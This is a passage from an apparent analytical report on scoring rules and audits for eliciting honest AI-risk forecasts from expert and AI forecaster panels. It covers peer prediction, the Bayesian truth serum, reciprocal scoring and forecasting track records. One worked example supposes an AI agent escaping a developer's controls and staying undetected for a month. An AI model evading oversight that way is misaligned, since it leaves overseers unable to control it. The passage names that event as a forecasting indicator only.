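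Peer prediction also has an equilibrium in which the regulator learns nothing. If both testers always report a pass, each is certain to receive $9,168, while a tester who switched to reporting a fail would get $7,844, so neither has a reason to change. Both earn more than the $7,795 they would average by reporting honestly, and they can do so without running the tests.

Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* suggests that one participant with a reputation for scrupulous honesty may be enough to make everyone expect honesty. But that depends on whom the regulator compares each report with. Suppose it picks one of four colleagues at random, and three of them always report a pass. A tester whose test failed then expects an 88% chance that the chosen colleague will report a pass, so lying still gives the tester a better expected score. The regulator would have to score everybody else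 against the honest colleague, who would need some other reward.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for the regulator to know what everyone believed beforehand. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the experts will choose each answer. An expert who chooses answer k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

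Here xₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and pⱼ is the share this expert predicted for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the experts collectively predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and α sets how much this part counts.

Suppose the regulator asks 100 experts whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. Thirty say yes, and each predicts that 35% will say yes. Seventy say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric means of the predicted shares are about 24% for yes and 75% for no.

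| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for answer | Score for prediction (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 24% | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| No | 70% | 75% | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Experts who say yes score higher although they are in the minority. Answering honestly raises an expert's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who would say yes expects more yes answers than experts who would say no do, and so expects the group to underestimate how many there will be.

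This works only if each expert believes that the others are honest and that everyone started with the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. That is doubtful for AI risk, where each camp may regard the other as fringe. The original method also needs a large group, because on a panel of five, one expert's answer changes the share of the panel giving that answer by 20 percentage points. Later versions work with smaller groups.

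The evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest is mixed. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites large online experiments in which it did. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, found the evidence "limited and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend any of them for use in policy. One problem is that few people can follow the formulas. In the experiment described earlier, many students misreported under the much simpler quadratic rule, and experts who don't understand the truth serum have to trust the regulator that it rewards honesty.

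### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a method that is much easier to explain. The organiser divides forecasters with excellent records into two teams and pays each one according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Suppose the penalty is $10,000 times the squared difference, and the other team's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 6%. A forecaster who said 8% loses $4, and one who said 16% loses $100.

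The forecasters must believe that the other team is trying to find the truth, and that careful work will lead both teams to similar answers. Karger and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree, so agreeing on any of these answers, including zero, is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, then agreeing on 500 million is the only equilibrium.

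An AI panel would also have easier numbers to agree on. LEAP, the expert survey described earlier, has published median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a forecaster could guess that the other team will stay near them. A published median is much easier to find than the most accurate answer, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues is the natural one to agree on if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy.

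Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. They recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win $100 for accuracy and another for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, while the control group's prizes were random. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

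| Group | Best guesses | Whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat random prizes and matched ordinary scoring on best guesses, but it did worse than ordinary scoring on the whole range (p = 0.03). When the ten questions were analysed separately, it beat random prizes at the usual level of significance on only two or three.

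This result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than people like themselves. Their instructions described the superforecasters as exceptionally accurate and said that being accurate was the best way to win. The questions also depended on public information, so hardly any participants would have known something the superforecasters had missed. An earlier experiment on film revenues, which Lehmann also reviews, paid people for being close to the group's median. They did better than chance but much worse than they did when scored against real results, though the two sets of films differed.

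In a second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on a question that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

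The same forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy, which could be checked later. Their median was about 280,000 for 2020, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. So although the two teams' agreement on the policies shows that they reasoned alike, it doesn't show that they were right.

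Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%. Their reasons included suspecting the other team of bias and having information that the other team probably lacked.

### Settling on a later forecast

A regulator can also compare today's report with the forecast of somebody who will know more. Suppose the panel's public forecast is 5%, an expert raises it to 15%, and a later expert who has seen the arguments and some new evidence settles on 14%. The regulator pays the first expert for the improvement:

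$10,000 × [(0.05 − 0.14)² − (0.15 − 0.14)²] = $80

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen developed this idea in 2023 as a self-resolving market, in which later forecasts take the place of the unknown outcome.

An expert can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly if they believe that the later forecaster will be honest, will learn everything the expert knows and will reason in the same way. The later forecast may be higher or lower than 15%, but the expert should expect it to be 15% on average. An expert who expects the later forecaster to dismiss the evidence and return to 8% will expect to earn the most by reporting 8%. If everyone expects the forecast to stay at 5% forever, anyone who raises it to 15% expects to lose $100, so nobody raises it.

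The last forecaster has no later forecast to be compared with. Miller and colleagues found the same weakness when reviewers report in turn. If the last reviewer has no reason to be honest, neither has the one before, and the incentive can disappear for every reviewer. They propose having the last three report in secret. With ten reviewers, the eighth is scored against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth. This restores an incentive for honesty, but the last three lose the advantage of being judged by someone better informed.

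### Keeping experts away from the answer key

A later forecaster who reads the earlier reports can learn from them but can also be misled. An expert who writes a persuasive but false argument for 15% may pull the later forecast towards 15% and then be rewarded for predicting that forecast.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a theoretical paper from July about paid advice that language models read and judge, calls the remedy settlement factorization. An expert's report may influence the decision, but it should have no separate influence on the "label", the result that determines the expert's pay. The expert shouldn't choose the later forecaster, for example, or write the summary that this person reads. In practice some influence will leak through, and Della Penna calculates how much an honest expert's incentives can survive. Honesty is safe if

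m > D + 2Lε

- m is the least that an expert would lose by lying if the label were clean.
- D is the most that the expert could gain by changing the decision.
- L is the difference between the highest and lowest payments.
- ε is the largest change in the label's probabilities that comes from the expert's report or from a bias in the evaluator.

The factor of 2 is needed because the leak can both lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying. In the example with the two testers, m is $309 and L is about $4,230. If a tester gains $100 from the decision and ε is 1%, the right-hand side is $185 and honesty is guaranteed. At 3% it is $354, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Doubling all the payments narrowly restores the guarantee, because m grows to $618 and the right-hand side only to $608. At 4%, the leak term alone is $338, which is more than m, and raising pay can't help because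 both grow at the same rate. To restore the guarantee, the regulator would have to use a clean label in about four cases out of ten, chosen at random so that the experts can't predict which.

Della Penna also shows why basing experts' pay on the panel's joint conclusion gives them little reason to be honest. Suppose a question has two parts, a group of experts studies each part, and each expert's evidence is right 70% of the time. If everyone's pay depends only on the panel's conclusion and the truth, honesty is worth at most 26% of the maximum payment with five experts on each part, and at most 3% with 21, because one expert's report rarely changes the conclusion. If the regulator instead bases each expert's pay on a comparison with the majority of the others who studied the same part, honesty is worth 23% with five experts and 37% with 21.

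A label that an expert can't influence may still be wrong, and experts can still agree to lie. Della Penna acknowledges both limits and proposes experiments to measure leakage, but hasn't run them.

### The expert who is right alone

Under all these methods, an expert who knows something the others don't can lose by reporting it honestly. Suppose four experts put the risk at 5% and a fifth has seen evidence that makes it 40%. If the regulator scores the fifth expert against the others' median on a $10,000 scale, reporting 40% earns $1,225 less than reporting 5%. The truth serum has no bias towards the majority, but a lone expert can still score badly. If the group predicted that 5% of experts would answer yes and only one in 100 does, that answer scores ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.6.

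Karger and colleagues reply that large teams share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for articles, but evidence about AI is often confidential. If each member has a 1% chance of discovering it, the chance that the whole team misses it is 61%. A member who does find it must still persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

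Experts may also care about the truth for its own sake. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to report. They prove that this leads to honesty if nobody has any view before seeing the evidence. AI experts have such views, often the same ones. Suppose an expert believes 15%, expects the others to average 8%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. The expert's best report is (15 + 3 × 8) / 4, or 9.75%, just below the threshold in the cyberattack case.

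It is better to reward the expert's evidence separately. In their later report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose contests in which one team writes explanations and another decides whether to change its forecasts after reading them. An explanation's score is the improvement in the readers' accuracy. If it moves their forecast from 10% to 20%, it scores 0.9² − 0.8² = 0.17 if the event happens and −0.03 if it doesn't. A lone expert can win such a contest by convincing others and being right, but only on questions that can eventually be checked.

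### Early events that divide the experts

This makes short-term indicators attractive. The regulator replaces part of the question about 2100 with questions about events that will be settled in a year or two, and scores the forecasts in the ordinary way.

A good indicator is one that the competing camps disagree about. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. A regulator who trusts them equally would combine these into an estimate of 13%. The worried expert also thinks it 60% likely that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will escape a developer's controls and stay undetected for a month, while the sceptic thinks it 10% likely. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises the regulator's trust in the worried expert from 50% to 86% and the combined estimate to 22%. If it doesn't, that trust falls to 31% and the estimate to 8%. If both experts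 had given the event a 50% chance, the result wouldn't have helped the regulator choose between them.

Karger and colleagues' report on existential risk adds a measure of whether an event would change the forecasters' minds in the same direction. Their "evidence ratio" is

|average forecast if the event happens − average forecast if it doesn't| / typical disagreement within each case

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If forecasters would average 14% after the event and 2% without it, and would typically differ by 4 percentage points in either case, the ratio is 12 divided by 4, or 3. The ratio is close to zero for an unrelated event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series. The event must also have a reasonable chance of happening, because the regulator will almost certainly learn nothing from a one-in-a-thousand event.

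Indicators quickly become outdated, however. In 2022, Karger and colleagues illustrated their method with a tree of events that began with an AI scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. Models have since become so good at programming that forecasters would hardly disagree about this event. Developers who know that regulators are watching a benchmark can also train a model to do well on it, and the score then shows less about the model's other abilities.

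Even a real warning can mislead, because a small disaster in 2028 might be a sign of worse to come, or it might frighten governments into adopting controls that prevent a larger one. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the connection between early events and distant outcomes weakens.

As with bonuses for short-term questions, experts with a stake can lie about the part that nobody scores. Suppose an expert thinks the 2028 event is 30% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is then 9.5%. By reporting the 20% risk as 30%, the expert can raise the overall estimate to 12.5% and still collect the full reward for an honest forecast of the event. The regulator can add more events between 2028 and 2100 so that it eventually scores more of the steps, and it can ask a separate team to estimate the steps it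 can't score.

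## Checking the panel's accuracy and honesty

Over several years, the regulator will build a record of what its panels forecast and what happened. It can use this record to learn how well members predict things that occur fairly often, such as test scores and ordinary cyberattacks, but it will learn much less about their judgement of rare disasters. It also can't infer honesty from accuracy, because honest and dishonest experts alike can be right or badly wrong.

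### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first gave their own forecasts and then discussed them online with fellow specialists or fellow superforecasters. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030, and sometimes also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

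*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The relative gap was wider for catastrophes caused by AI, where the medians were 12% and about 2%.

Nobody can check those figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

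| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, but anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on every one, so these are hardly four separate successes. Specialists also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may simply expect a lot of progress in their own fields, which makes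 their forecasts more accurate when a field is moving fast.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups.

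The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of the risks by 2100. A regulator therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the 12% and 2% estimates.

Good overall accuracy can also hide a problem in the area that matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

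### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP is younger than the tournament, but some of its forecasts already look out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of the rise the median expert had forecast by the end of the year.

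An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also underestimated AI progress. It forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026, but a model reached 33% soon afterwards.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI solved one of the problems in 2026, so the median forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution within the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

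Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The comparison is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include and had also underestimated progress. Some forecasts don't fit the pattern. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the numbers in their own scenario and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

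All these forecasts concern what AI can do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics and culture, where extending a trend line often doesn't work. The hypothetical regulator's question requires knowledge of both AI capabilities and human behavior, because a capable model causes no loss until someone uses it in an attack.

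### Human and AI forecasters

AI systems have become good enough at forecasting that the regulator has to consider them for the panel too. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the design. The bots qualify for the team on separate questions and can't see the professionals' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

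100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which is like giving an event 41% when the professionals give it 50%. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. By the summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, the average was −0.26, or 49.9% against 50%, a gap well within the range of luck. People still took the top four individual places.

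The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test shows the same change. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

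The superforecasters in that comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI with old forecasts by people working alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round for the autumn.

A more serious problem for the regulator is that many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems see the market price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Questions about a confidential, unreleased model won't have a market price.

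The regulator also needs conditional forecasts, one for release and one for delay. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, researchers at the institute found AI much worse at these than at ordinary questions, and that they think it still trails the best superforecasters. They are now testing forecasts on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. A regulator can't do this with a release, and people can rarely check conditional forecasts about real decisions, but the game may give some idea of who is good at making them.

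### Whom to appoint

None of these records justifies a panel of only one kind of forecaster. The regulator should give more weight to AI specialists on what the new model can do, because superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Such underestimates can lower the final risk estimate. In the earlier example of a cyberattack with three steps, if superforecasters gave the first step a probability of 20% instead of 50%, the estimated risk would fall from 4% to 1.6%.

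Generalists have more to offer on the later steps, where the task is to estimate how often criminals succeed and specialists' knowledge of AI doesn't help much. The regulator can cheaply add a few AI forecasters and show their answers beside the panel's. It should choose those with the best records, since in the Metaculus contest a team of all 274 bots scored −12, far worse than the top ten. It should also ask for a plain extrapolation of the trend, because such extrapolations have been more accurate than many experts.

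Todd's result complicates any rule about conflicts of interest, because the company leaders who were most accurate about the speed of AI progress also have the most money at stake. They can still be useful witnesses, but being accurate about AI progress in public interviews doesn't guarantee that they will be honest about their own company's model.

### Sixty releases without an incident

Suppose one expert gives every release a 1% chance of a billion-dollar incident and another gives every release 5%. The probability that 60 releases pass without an incident is 0.99^60, or 55%, if the first expert is right, and 0.95^60, or 4.6%, if the second is. Sixty releases without an incident therefore favour the lower figure by about 12 to 1. A regulator that had thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the first a 92% chance of being right.

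Twenty clean releases are much weaker evidence. The chance of seeing them is 82% if the lower figure is right and 36% if the second expert is right. This favours the lower figure by only 2.3 to 1 and leaves a 30% chance that the second expert is right. At ten releases a year, the regulator would wait two years for this evidence and six years for the stronger result, by which time both the experts and the models would probably have changed.

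People could easily misread a single incident. After one incident in 60 releases, the evidence still favours the expert who said 1% over the one who said 5%, by 2.3 to 1, but newspapers would probably say the 5% expert was right. Brier scores are just as sensitive to one incident. Each clean release puts the 1% expert ahead by 0.0024, and one incident sets that expert back by 0.0776, which wipes out the lead from about 32 clean releases.

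Even these odds are too generous, because they are calculated as if every release were an independent trial. Sixty releases may include forty small updates that share the same safeguards, so the regulator has learned less than it would from sixty independent trials. The record also covers only models that the regulator released, which are mostly those the panel thought safe.

Smaller incidents provide evidence faster. Suppose one expert expects a $10 million attack after 20% of releases and another after 50%. If two out of ten releases lead to such an attack, the evidence favours the first expert by about 7 to 1. That is stronger evidence than twenty releases without an incident could provide about the rare event. The regulator could ask for forecasts at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and score the forecasts of smaller losses while it waits for evidence on the larger ones. An expert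 who judges common attacks well may still misjudge the largest ones, for much the same reasons that Cooke's test questions are of limited use.

### An audit of honesty

Misreporting can leave patterns in the estimates even when nobody knows the outcome. All these patterns also have innocent causes, and most people who show one will be honest. Suppose one expert in twenty misreports, and a pattern appears in 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. Among 1,000 experts, 40 misreporters and 190 honest people will show the pattern, so about five out of six people who show it are honest. Auditors should therefore question these experts before accusing any of them.

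Checking starts before the first panel meets, when the record-keeper is told to keep every first estimate, its date, the written reasons and the exact wording of the question. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether a final report of 24% started as 24% or as 8%. A big change in the direction that suits a member deserves a closer look. But members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good evidence, and their notes on what persuaded them will often explain the change.

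The auditor then compares each member's answers to related questions. Suppose a member gives 50%, 20% and 40% for the three steps of an incident, which multiply to 4%, but gives 15% for the whole incident. The member may have exaggerated only the headline figure, or may have thought of a route that the three steps omit, such as an attack by a government instead of a criminal group. The auditor should ask every member about such gaps, including members whose answers the regulator likes, to avoid the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey. A member who lies consistently across all the answers will still pass this check.

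Next, the auditor looks for reports just beyond the point where they change the decision. That point is the 10% threshold if the panel votes, but it depends on the other members' reports if the panel averages. It was 24% for the expert who wanted to raise the invented panel's mean to 10%. The auditor can calculate this point for each member of each past panel and see whether the member's report fell just above or just below it. Suppose 16 reports were close to it, and 12 of them were on the side of delay. If reports were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 12 would be on the side of delay about 4% of the time.

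A cluster of reports at 25%, just above the 24% threshold, is suspicious, but people also like round numbers. The auditor should check whether reports of 25% are equally common on panels where they couldn't have changed the decision. Honest experts may also think hardest about cases near the threshold, sincerely conclude that the model should be delayed, and adjust their figure to match.

Comparing reports from before and after the regulator announces its threshold is a more direct test, provided that the experts couldn't already work out the threshold from the costs. But beliefs also change for other reasons. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with no announced threshold to influence their answers. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between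 the two surveys, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The regulator can separate the two effects by telling a random half of the members the threshold first. If that half's average then rises from 8% to 11% and the other half's rises from 8% to 9.5%, the announcement accounts for about 1.5 points of the increase. Five people are too few for this test, so the regulator would have to combine results from many panels. Even then, a real effect might not come from dishonesty, because experts can infer from the threshold how much the regulator thinks is at risk, and knowing the threshold may make them work harder.

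Comparing members with and without stakes also takes a lot of data. The invented panel's five reports have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, the auditor would need roughly 160 reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Comparing members of the same panel with each other would reduce the number, because it removes the variation that comes from some models being more dangerous than others.

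A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that anyone lied. People with shares in a developer often know its models better, and they may have bought the shares because they already thought the technology was safe. Honest groups can also differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the risk of an AI catastrophe almost six times as high as superforecasters did, although no regulator was going to act on their answers. The auditor should at least compare people from the same profession, and treat any remaining difference as a reason to examine their evidence.

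The last step is to bring in an outside reviewer who sees the record and can publish without the regulator's permission. METR didn't have that freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. The regulator can have a short period to point out confidential details, but it shouldn't be able to stop the review. If the questions are public, readers can also provide some useful criticism for free. In November 2025, readers discussing *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the report had presented one result as a probability, when the survey had asked what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and the report now gives the average expert's prediction that 23% of panel members will choose the "rapid" scenario. An audit of the experts' honesty would not have caught this mistake, because it was in the description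 of their answers.

Reviewers have interests as well. Good Judgment competes with the AI forecasters it criticises. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) concludes that bots have come close to the best humans, and de Neufville works with a company that makes such bots. The regulator should ask reviewers to make the same declarations as panel members.

### After a bad result

The regulator's response should depend on what went wrong. If several members were inconsistent in the same way, the question is probably at fault, and the regulator should reword it. But after a rewording, nobody can tell whether later estimates differ because judgement improved or because the question changed. To see how much the wording matters, the regulator can give half the members the old version and half the new one for one round.

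The regulator should replace a member who hid a stake, however accurate that member has been. It should also replace one who shows the same unexplained pattern on panel after panel. A single extreme estimate isn't enough reason to replace someone. If the expert who estimated 40% lost their place after a year without an incident, the remaining members would learn to stay close to the average, and the regulator would miss the warnings it most needs.

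Payments are worth changing when members put in too little effort, for example when they write two-line reasons and predict test scores less accurately than a simple trend does. The regulator could pay for more preparation or raise the bonuses on short questions. Neither would do much about a member with $40,000 at stake, who should be a witness instead of a panel member.

If nothing else works, the regulator can give the panel less weight. Suppose past incidents and a few AI forecasters suggest a risk of 3%, while the panel says 13.2%. With half the weight on the panel, the combined figure is 8.1% and the regulator releases the model. With 70%, it is 10.1% and the regulator delays. Because the weight alone can change the decision, the regulator has to set it before the next panel reports. It should also check whether the panel's past estimates were too high or too low. Forecasters have mostly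 underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.
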